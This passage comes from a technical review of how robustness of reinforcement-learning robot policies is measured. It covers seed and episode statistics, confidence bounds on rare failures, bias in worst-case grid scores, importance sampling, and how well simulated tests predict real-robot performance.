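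One way to read these results is that robustness is a collection of separate properties, so calling an agent "robust" means nothing without naming the perturbation. The reversals in ranking support this reading, especially that between SGQN and PIE-G, which start out equal but each lead by a wide margin under different perturbations. The example of the gentle and forceful policies also gives a simple mechanical reason to expect reversals.

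On the other reading, the perturbations in these benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as in kind, so an agent may do worse under one perturbation only because that perturbation is harder. This objection applies to much of the evidence cited for treating robustness to different perturbations as separate properties, including the contrast between gravity and blur and the PPO results from Robust-Gymnasium. The severity levels in *RobustRLlib* do not remove the problem, because nobody has matched them for difficulty across perturbations.

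Raw scores can also make robustness look more unified than it is. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-Bench*, trained four algorithms to control a simulated human body with 416 muscles and measured the area under the success curve for three kinds of perturbation:

| Algorithm | Success in the training environment | Disturbed actions | Disturbed observations | Disturbed muscle strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
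| DynSyn-SAC | 52.0 | 46.7 | 43.4 | 34.8 |
| DepRL | 48.4 | 53.1 | 38.1 | 39.8 |
| SAC | 12.8 | 15.4 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The two strong algorithms beat the two weak ones under every perturbation, but they also beat them in the training environment. Their lead therefore mostly reflects which algorithms learned the tasks at all, rather than a single robustness property. Which of the two strong algorithms does better depends on the perturbation.

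A single number therefore does not appear to rank policies correctly under every perturbation. Still, robustness to different perturbations does seem related, because it partly carried over in the tool-use experiments, and domain randomisation helped PPO against noise in the tests by Glossop and colleagues. A good result under one perturbation is weak evidence that a policy will do well under another, and does not replace testing it.

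To measure how much robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over to others, an experimenter could compare several dozen policies with similar nominal returns, so that differences in basic skill are not mistaken for robustness. For each kind of perturbation, the experimenter would adjust the strength until a separate reference group of policies lost, say, 30 per cent of its nominal return on average. The experimenter would then test every policy under several perturbations of each kind, record the share of nominal return it kept under each one, and correlate those shares across policies.

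If robustness were one property, a policy's result under sensor noise would predict its result under changed mass as well as it predicts its result under another type of sensor noise. If the properties were separate, results would correlate within each kind and hardly at all between kinds. Noisy measurements lower every correlation, so the experimenter should measure each kind twice with independent episodes and correct for this with a standard formula:

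$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}},$$

where $r_{12}$ is the observed correlation between the two kinds, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the correlations between repeated measurements of the same kind. An observed correlation of 0.4 looks weak, but if repeated measurements correlate at only 0.5, the corrected value is 0.8.

A companion experiment would train policies against one kind of perturbation, test them on the others at matched difficulty, and compare them with a control group trained for equally long without perturbations. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but with one small model and without matching difficulty. *RobustRLlib* already has the algorithms, seeds and paired episodes for both experiments, but it would need to match the difficulty of its perturbations and extend its comparison between kinds of perturbation beyond the hopper.

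## What a finite number of test runs can establish

A published robustness score is an average over a sample of episodes, trained policies and perturbations. Repeating the test with new samples would give a different score. Researchers usually have far more episodes than trained policies. With five seeds and 20 episodes per condition, for example, the 220 single-factor settings of Chen and colleagues make 22,000 episodes per algorithm, but the episodes on any one task all come from the same five networks.

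### Why extra episodes don't replace extra training runs

A training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices made during learning. *GzDRL* (2026) tested the seed's effect on a simulated hovering task. The learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely. Everything else was the same, including the 20 test episodes.

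Suppose the policies that an algorithm produces differ in expected return with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and the returns of a single policy vary between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If a researcher trains $S$ policies and runs each for $E$ episodes, the standard error of the algorithm's mean return is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{S E}}.$$

With returns between 0 and 1, $\sigma_s = 0.15$ and $\sigma_e = 0.3$, this gives:

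| Policies | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.037 |

Running a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the error, because the first term doesn't contain $E$. Using fifty policies with two episodes each halves the error, but training them takes ten times as much compute.

Which term matters depends on the claim. "Domain randomisation makes PPO more robust" is a claim about the policies the algorithm tends to produce, so testing it takes many seeds. "This network can balance this cart" is about a single policy, so the seed term drops out and running more episodes can make the estimate as precise as needed. *RoboPSer* (2026), on a robot hand that spins pens, made one training run per configuration on the real hand and then tested the resulting controller in 10 to 50 trials.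 Its 95 per cent intervals therefore apply only to that controller and don't show how well one from a second training run would perform.

Chan and colleagues measure reliability by computing the interquartile range and CVaR separately over time within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated episodes of a fixed policy. An algorithm can do well across episodes but badly across training runs if each of its policies is consistent but some are consistently poor.

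Treating dependent results as independent makes a test look more precise than it is. In the first row of the table, the 100 episodes give only about as much information as 21 independent ones, because episodes of the same policy have similar results. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots that work through a series of jobs without a reset, has the same problem within a run, because each job starts from the state the last one left. It recommends either counting runs rather than jobs or correcting for the dependence.

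### How precisely episodes measure one policy

For a single policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that holds whatever the distribution of returns looks like, provided that the episodes are independent and every return lies between 0 and 1. If $\bar{X}$ is the average of $n$ returns and $J$ is the true expected return, then

$$\Pr\bigl(|\bar{X} - J| \ge t\bigr) \le 2 e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. With 100 episodes, the average is within about 0.14 of the true mean at 95 per cent confidence. With 20 episodes the margin is 0.30, and reducing it to 0.01 requires about 18,400 episodes.

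Other formulas give narrower intervals by relying on more assumptions. When the true success rate is near 50 per cent, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 episodes and 30 points with ten.

Telling two policies apart takes more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 356 trials per policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing both policies from the same starting conditions helps, because an unusually hard start then affects both. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calculates that 57 such matched pairs of trials are enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points if the two policies get different outcomes in 30 per cent of pairs.

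An experimenter can also stop as soon as the evidence is clear by using a sequential test, which corrects for checking the results repeatedly. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every trial makes it more likely that a "significant" gap will appear by chance. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that reduced the number of trials by up to 32 per cent. Scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure can reduce it further. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that needed 80 trials when scored as success or failure and 18 with a graded score.

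Failures that never occur in the test need a separate calculation. If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. One can rule out any $p$ for which this chance is below 5 per cent, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
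| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

On a real robot, three million ten-second episodes would take almost a year of continuous running, and a single failure would spoil the result.

### How many training runs

The usual advice on seeds goes back to two papers. In one of them, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO on the half-cheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave $p = 0.0016$.

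I would not rely on that p-value. It comes from averaging tests along the whole learning curve, and some of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five will show a striking difference by chance. But the experiment does show that five runs per method can produce an apparent difference where none exists. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

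Varying the seed also doesn't capture differences between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues compared three published implementations of TRPO on the half-cheetah with the same network size and found mean returns of 1,939, 834 and 205.

The number of seeds needed depends on the spread between runs, $\sigma$, and the difference one wants to detect, $\Delta$. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, each method needs about

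$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, found a spread of 5 percentage points between runs. That works out at 16 runs per method to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. On a robot task with the average spread and gap that RRLS reported between M2TD3 and domain randomisation in the worst case, it would take about 80 runs per method, and RRLS had ten.

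In the other paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience per game. They then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. It took 50 to 100 runs to get a reasonably narrow confidence interval for the median score across games. Even with 100 runs, comparing an algorithm with itself could show a difference of 20 per cent.

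Few laboratories can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a bootstrap interval. Researchers draw runs at random, with replacement, from the ones they have, recompute the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all the runs, because it varies less from one set of runs to the next.

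The interquartile mean seems a poor choice for measuring robustness, though, because it discards the lowest quarter of the runs, where the failures are. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed, and all of the failed runs were outside the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. A confidence interval for the mean would show even less about these failures, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows, while the share of failures stays the same.

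Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' returns, as a share of the possible range of returns. Over 21 tasks that the algorithms they compared could learn, this share averaged 29 per cent for PPO and 20 per cent for SAC when each run's return was averaged over the whole of training. Over the last 100,000 steps, which are closer to how a finished policy performs, the figures were 33 and 25 per cent. The measure needs many runs, because five are too few to estimate a 5th percentile well.

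The argument about clean episodes also applies to training seeds. If 30 per cent of training runs on a task fail, a researcher who trains five times will see no failure 17 per cent of the time, and one who trains three times will see none 34 per cent of the time. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 95 per cent intervals for the chance that a new seed succeeds. Even when all 50 seeds had succeeded, the interval included failure rates of up to 7 per cent. By the same formula, the interval for five successes out of five includes failure rates of up to 43 per cent.

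Small samples also make the intervals unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow, because resampling three runs only reproduces the same three values. They consider the method usable with a handful of runs, but Jordan and colleagues conclude that one can't trust such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark on safe reinforcement learning, the margin of error averaged about 90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five.

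Chan and colleagues use a permutation test to compare algorithms. It pools the runs of both, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and counts how often these groups differ by at least as much as the original ones. With three runs per algorithm on a single task, there are only 20 possible splits, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10 and no result can be significant at the 5 per cent level.

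### Whether researchers follow the advice

Recent reviews suggest that researchers only partly follow this advice. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), researchers working on Atari games have largely settled on scores that combine several games and seeds, but still rank algorithms by comparing only the final totals. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviewed 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found evidence of repeated training in ten. Abuelsamen read 113 papers on robot hands, of which only 70 state the number of trials. Where papers give a number of trials per condition, the median has been near 20 every year since 2024.

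None of these checks counted robustness tests. RRLS and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues did repeat their training, but with far fewer runs than the 50 to 100 that Agarwal and colleagues found were needed to estimate medians.

### The settings between the grid points

Running more episodes and seeds makes the scores at the tested perturbations more precise, but it doesn't measure performance at untested ones. Seven parameters with ten values each give ten million settings. At 20 episodes per setting and one second of computing per episode, testing them all would take one processor over six years.

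Even a full grid leaves gaps between the tested values. A walking robot that does well at a friction of 0.4 and at 0.5 could still fall at 0.45. To rule that out, the experimenter has to assume a limit on how quickly the return changes with friction. For example, suppose each parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and tested at ten evenly spaced values, and the return changes by at most 2 per unit of any parameter. A point midway between two neighboring tested values is then $1/18$ away from either, so its return is at most about 0.11 lower than theirs.

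With seven parameters, a setting can be midway between tested values on all of them at once, so the score could drop by as much as $7 \times 0.11 \approx 0.78$. A policy that scored 0.80 at all ten million tested settings could therefore score as low as 0.02 at a setting between them.

The rate of 2 was also a guess. The true rate may be far higher if a slight change in the physics makes the agent fall over, as it did with the hoppers trained at a single torso mass.

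### Why the lowest average is too low

Researchers who report the minimum over a grid tend to underestimate a policy's worst-case return because of sampling noise. Suppose that a policy's true expected return is 0.80 at all 1,000 settings of a three-parameter grid, and that single returns have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 20 episodes per setting, each average has a standard error of 0.045. The lowest of the 1,000 averages is, on average, about 3.2 standard errors below 0.80, so the researcher would report a worst case of about 0.66.

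Each setting's average is an unbiased estimate of the agent's performance there, but the lowest average tends to underestimate performance in the worst setting, because picking the lowest favors settings where the runs happened to go badly. If all settings are equally hard, this bias grows slowly with their number, from about 1.5 standard errors with ten settings to 2.5 with 100. It nearly vanishes if one setting is much worse than the rest, because luck then has little influence on which average is lowest.

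The true worst setting probably isn't on the grid, so testing only grid points tends to overestimate an agent's worst-case performance. Keeping the lowest of many noisy scores tends to underestimate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. This second error also affects attacks, where researchers such as Zhang and colleagues keep the worst result from hundreds of adversaries.

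The opposite happens when people report a maximum. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, had looked better than an older algorithm, DER, partly because CURL's developers had used a scoring method that involved taking a maximum. DER did far better than CURL's published result when it was scored the same way.

The simplest remedy is to run the policy again at the lowest-scoring setting, say for 100 new episodes, and to report only the new average. This average is unbiased for that setting if the new episodes are independent of the old ones. However, the setting may not be the worst on the grid, because the true worst one may have scored higher by chance in the first round. An experimenter can reduce that risk by re-running the 20 lowest-scoring settings, then running the lowest of those a third time.

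*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) applies this remedy to training runs. An AI system proposes changes to a learning algorithm, and the framework re-runs the most promising candidates on seeds that were not used to choose them. The framework accepts a change only if the improvement is at least twice the normal variation between seeds.

Another way is to widen the intervals until all of them hold at once. In Hoeffding's inequality, this means dividing 0.05 by the number of settings. With 100 episodes at each of 1,000 settings, the margin grows from 0.14 to 0.23, and the lowest average minus 0.23 is a valid lower bound on the worst case over the grid. This method requires no assumption about which setting is worst, but it takes 100,000 episodes.

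### Searching for rare failures

When failures are rare, random testing takes many episodes to find one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that learned to stand in 300,000 training episodes. When started from random positions, the trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent needed to learn the task.

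The agent fell much more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues used the records of those episodes to train a second network, which took the starting position and the stage of training and predicted the chance of a fall. To search for a failure, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the fully trained agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

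Across five humanoid agents, the search took a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. A simpler search, which restarted the humanoid from positions that had led to falls in training, took about 10,000 episodes. For a simulated car that could hit a wall, the first search took five episodes and random testing took about 1,000.

The search finds a failure but doesn't measure how often failures happen, because it deliberately picks hard cases. Importance sampling corrects for that. The experimenter draws starting positions $x_i$ from a distribution $q$ that favours risky ones, and multiplies each failure by the position's probability under the ordinary distribution $p$ divided by its probability under $q$, so that failures from positions that $q$ favours count for less:

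$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 1 per cent of starting positions are risky, that the agent falls in 1 per cent of the episodes that begin there, and that it never falls elsewhere. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary episodes contain one fall on average. If half of the test episodes start from risky positions, there will be about 50 falls. Each counts for $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and the estimate again comes to 1 in 10,000, with much less noise.

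The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ gives some probability to every position from which the agent might fall. But it can still be too low most of the time, with occasional estimates that are much too high making up the difference on average. Suppose that the agent also falls once in 10,000 episodes from the positions that the predictor rates as safe, so that the true failure rate is about twice as high. The 5,000 test episodes from those positions will contain no fall 61 per cent of the time, and the estimate will then stay near 1 in 10,000.

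As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the method depends on the predictor, which is built on the assumption that weak agents fail in ways related to the failures of the finished one. If training removes every early kind of failure and leaves a new kind, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places. Any failure the search finds is real, however poor the predictor, but finding none is weak evidence of safety.

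### Drawing perturbations at random

Instead of using the grid, an experimenter can specify a probability distribution over perturbations and sample from it. Suppose the experimenter samples 300 combinations of mass, friction and other parameters, and runs the frozen policy for one episode under each. If no episode fails, the earlier calculation shows with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of new episodes sampled the same way.

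The same reasoning applies to returns. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of new episodes will have a return below the lowest of the 300 observed. Because the lowest return may be a fluke, one can also use the fifth lowest, which raises the bound to about 3 per cent.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this calculation, so three hundred episodes give the same guarantee for seven parameters as for one. A grid over seven parameters would have needed ten million settings. The guarantee doesn't require smoothness, but the draws must be independent and must not have been used to choose the policy, since a policy chosen on the same data needs a different bound.

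Uniform sampling can miss the worst case. A policy that fails whenever all seven parameters are in the lower half of their ranges fails in only 0.8 per cent of uniform draws, and a test of 300 draws has about a one in ten chance of including none of those failures. Yet the engineer may be worried about just such a combination, such as a light, weak robot on a slippery floor.

The bound also holds only for the stated distribution of conditions. *Physical AI* likewise warns that success rates from repeated trials don't establish robustness once conditions shift. An engineer who doesn't know the true distribution can still use the test if they know a limit on how far it differs from the stated one. For example, if no combination of conditions is more than five times as common in use as in the test, a failure rate of at most 1 per cent in the test means at most 5 per cent in use. No such limit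 exists for conditions that the test distribution never produces, such as loose gears when the simulator doesn't model them, so the test gives no bound for those.

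## Whether simulated tests predict real performance

Loose gears are only one of many ways in which a real robot can differ from its simulator. Suppose that the real machine's difference from the nominal simulator corresponds to some perturbation $u^\star$, and that a policy's simulated return under $u^\star$ is within $e$ of its real return. If $u^\star$ belongs to the perturbation set $U$, then

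$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{u \in U} J(\pi, u) - e.$$

The real difference therefore has to be in the set, or close enough to a member of the set that the return changes little between the two, and the simulator has to respond to that difference much as the real world does. Researchers can't determine $u^\star$ or $e$ from simulation alone, so they have to run the same policies on hardware.

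*Physical AI* sorts the possible mismatches between simulation and reality into four gaps. The simulated dynamics may be wrong because a parameter is off or the simulator lacks a mechanism. The simulated sensor readings may be wrong. Training may leave out situations that the robot meets. The simulator may count the wrong things as success, such as a part that reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture. A sweep over friction or sensor noise would not expose that last error.

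### Nine navigation policies, run twice

The usual check goes back to *Sim2Real Predictivity* by Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019). They used a version of PPO to train nine policies that drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. They then built three obstacle courses, scanned them in 3D and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each policy made 45 runs on the robot and 45 matching runs in the simulator, 810 in all. The robot runs took 40.5 hours.

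Across the nine policies, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 would mean that real rates rise in a straight line with simulated ones. Nearly every policy almost always succeeded in the simulator, while real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also penalises detours, had a correlation of 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of policies still ranked in a different order in the simulator than in reality.

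One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, whereas the real robot stops on contact. Some policies learned to use sliding as a shortcut. On the second score, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.77 in the simulated courses and 0.61 on the robot. Kadian and colleagues write that such policies fail disastrously in reality, which seems too strong, since the other six averaged only 0.55 on the robot. Those six had also trained with noisy motion, so sliding wasn't the only difference between the groups. It is clearer that sliding inflated the simulated score, which exceeded the real one by 0.16 for the policies trained with sliding and by 0.08 for the others.

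The researchers then tried 22 combinations of sliding and motion noise in the simulator. With sliding off and no noise, the correlation between simulated and real success rose to 0.844. They used the same nine policies to choose this setting and to score it, so part of the improvement may be luck. With only nine policies, the 95 per cent interval around 0.844 is also wide, running from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

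Matching the simulator to the real set-up can matter even more. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between performance on a general simulated benchmark and performance on real robots, and 0.895 when the simulations were built to mirror the real tasks.

### The right order with the wrong success rates

A high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated success rates are right. Take three policies:

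| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 50% |
| Q | 80% | 40% |
| R | 70% | 30% |

The correlation is exactly 1, so the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but every simulated success rate is 40 points too high. An engineer could use these results to pick P as the best of the three, but one who requires 85 per cent success before deployment would wrongly approve it. The error also affects robustness scores. If a perturbation lowered one policy's success rates from P's to Q's, the policy would retain 89 per cent of its performance in simulation but only 80 per cent in reality.

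Published results can look like this too. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot-arm set-ups. Its policies learned from recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, as in most recent studies of this kind, but the check works the same way for any fixed policy. With six policies and usually 54 to 75 real trials per policy and task, the correlation averaged 0.924 over three tasks. The researchers repeated part of the comparison in a second simulator. These are the success rates for picking up a can:

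| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92% | 44% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 41% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 38% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 2% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13% | 4% |

The correlation is 0.973, although the simulated rates are half the real ones or less.

Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ among $N$ policies, it is

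$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

The penalty for swapping two policies is larger when their real performance differs more. The measure is 0 for P, Q and R, so it does not reflect the 40-point error either.

The gap between simulated and real success can vary by policy and task, so a few real trials may not be enough to correct for it. In *DREAM* (2026) the gap was fairly steady, with simulated success usually 7 to 14 points below real success. But *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark, and often succeeded on the real robot. In *X2Real* (2026), simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.74 across tasks, but one policy placed glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real trials and in none of the simulated ones.

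Some recent correlations are higher still. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 against 752 real picking tasks, and *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a learned video model as its simulator, reports 0.989 over eight policies. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its correlation over 16 combinations of method and task, because a correlation over the four methods on one task would be unstable. But pooling tasks can produce a high correlation just because the same tasks are easy in simulation and in reality, even if the simulator ranks the methods badly on each task.

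### Whether perturbations do the same damage

Predicting robustness requires more than predicting nominal success, because each perturbation also has to do about as much damage in the simulator as in reality. Li and colleagues compared five visual changes, using real results from an earlier study. For one version of RT-1, success changed by these amounts, in percentage points and ignoring the direction:

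| Change | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 5 | 3 |
| Lighting | 6 | 8 |
| Extra objects | 8 | 11 |
| Table texture | 14 | 39 |
| Camera position | 47 | 46 |

The correlation between simulated and real effects is 0.831, but much of it comes from the camera changes, and a new table texture had a far smaller effect in the simulator than in reality. Comparing only the size of the effects, not their direction, also hides the fact that changed lighting raised success in the simulator.

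*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tasks in three simulators and on real arms, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the objects or the wording of the instruction. They correlated each simulator's ranking of the policies with the real ranking under the same kind of change. The rank correlations averaged 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. In the real trials, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most. REALM ranked all four kinds of change in the correct order of severity, while VLA-Arena ranked layout as the most severe. With only five policies, a random ranking would reach 0.70 about 12 per cent of the time, so the differences between simulators are uncertain.

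Evidence on reinforcement learning and physical disturbances is scarcer. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) tested 13 policies from two training runs by having a real humanoid robot step in place. Training reward correlated negatively with the policies' ranking on the real robot. Two simulated tests, one without disturbances and one with a trained adversary, each had a rank correlation below 0.25 with the real results. The policies came from late in training, when rewards had levelled off, so there may have been little difference between them to detect.

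In the real tests, five other policies controlled a robot walking over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. In simulation, forces of up to 20 newtons pushed the robot's ankles and feet instead. When the policies were scored by nearly the full training reward, their simulated ranking matched their real one exactly. When they were scored only by how steady the torso was, the rank correlation between simulated and real results was −0.3. A simulator that predicts one score may therefore fail to predict another, even for the same policies under the same disturbances.

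Khor and Weng suggest ranking policies by a pessimistic average, which gives more weight to simulated states with low rewards. This raised the correlation to 0.55 in the first test and 0.9 in the second, at the best levels of pessimism. Their proof that this never ranks policies worse than the plain simulated average can't hold in general. In a perfect simulator, the plain average always gives the right order, while the pessimistic one may put a steady policy above a better but more variable one.

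### A four-legged robot beyond its training range

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, describe a case where randomised training transferred well. They trained a policy for a four-legged robot in one simulator, varying friction from 0.5 to 1.5, motor strength by 20 per cent either way, the load by 1 kg either way and the control delay up to 20 milliseconds. They scored it in a second simulator under altered loads, friction, delays and sensor noise. Then they put it on the real robot beside three policies trained by earlier methods:

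| Policy | Simulated score | Sideways pulls survived | Stair steps | 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 0.67 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 | 17 of 20 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 | 0 of 20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 | 0 of 20 |

The stairs had a friction coefficient of 0.38 and the obstacle was higher than the 27.5 cm training maximum, so the new policy worked in conditions slightly outside its training range. Randomisation alone doesn't explain the result, because the earlier methods apparently trained with the same settings and did much worse. The simulated scores ranked the policies in the same order as the pulls did, though CTS and HIM swapped places on the stairs. The 85 steps were part of a staircase climb, so they aren't 85 independent trials.

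### Joining a few real trials to many simulated ones

Real trials can also correct a simulated average directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in $n$ real environments and in a simulated copy of each, and then in $N$ further simulated environments. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ the score in its simulated copy, the simplest version of their estimate is

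$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the policy averages 0.72 in 700 simulated environments. In 60 other environments, it averages 0.60 in reality and 0.70 in simulated copies. The simulator overestimates performance by 0.10 there, so the estimate of real performance is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. A 95 per cent confidence interval for this estimate combines two intervals, one for the 0.72 average and one for the average difference between real and simulated scores (here −0.10). Their error probabilities must sum to 5 per cent, and adding their lower limits and their upper limits gives the final interval.

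The correction is uncertain because it rests on only $n$ real results. If real and simulated scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, their difference has variance $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ exceeds one half, so at lower correlations it is better to ignore the simulator. At higher correlations, more simulation narrows the interval, but only to a limit set by the variance of the difference, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also explains.

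This $\rho$ is across environments for a single policy, whereas the earlier correlations were across policies. A simulator may rank policies well and still fail to predict which objects a given policy will drop.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with 60 real objects at a time. For one policy, $\rho$ was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90 per cent interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Getting the same precision from real tests alone would have taken about a third more objects, with five robot runs per object. For a second policy, $\rho$ was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real tests needed by about a fifth. With easier starting positions, $\rho$ fell to −0.05 and the simulations didn't help.

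The guarantee assumes that scores are bounded and that all the environments are independent draws from one distribution, with the real ones chosen at random among them. The experiment met these assumptions only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, and the researchers removed those with no real counterpart. If the extra objects are harder, the estimate will be too low and the correction won't fix it. The interval also covers only the average over that distribution, not the worst case.

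A related method, control variates, multiplies the simulated scores by a factor chosen to minimize the variance. With the ideal factor, any nonzero correlation between simulated and real scores helps. But the experimenter has to estimate the variance from the same few real trials, so the confidence interval's coverage isn't guaranteed in small samples. When Badithela and colleagues tested the method using one simulator in place of the real world, the intervals appeared to miss the true average more often as they added simulations.

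*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a betting method. In the standard form of such methods, a statistician bets on real trials against each candidate value of the average performance. If the candidate is right, the bets are fair, and a stake of 1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever growing to 20. The candidates for which the stake stays below 20 form a 95 per cent confidence interval. A simulator can help choose the bets, and a bad one widens the interval but does not invalidate it. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends the approach so that the experimenter may stop testing at any time.

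### Measuring the range on the machine

Any set of test conditions, however wide, leaves some out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives a simulated example. A humanoid trained with domain randomisation was commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second, but it didn't move forward at all when its joints were springy, which training had not included. With a policy trained with disturbances to the joint torques, it walked at 0.36 metres per second.

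One reply is that engineers can measure the parameter ranges instead of guessing them. Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping until its motion matched the recordings. With these values, the ranking error on the can task was 0.031, against 0.070 and 0.100 for two less accurate settings. Other parameters mattered less. When they varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction from 0.25 to 2, the correlation with real performance stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, though success rates changed by up to 15 per cent.

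Measurement can also go wrong. Kadian and colleagues started with a motion-noise model that others had measured on the same type of robot, but their simulator predicted real performance best with that noise switched off. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that, in a test that moved walking policies from one simulator to another, a standard fitting method estimated friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25.

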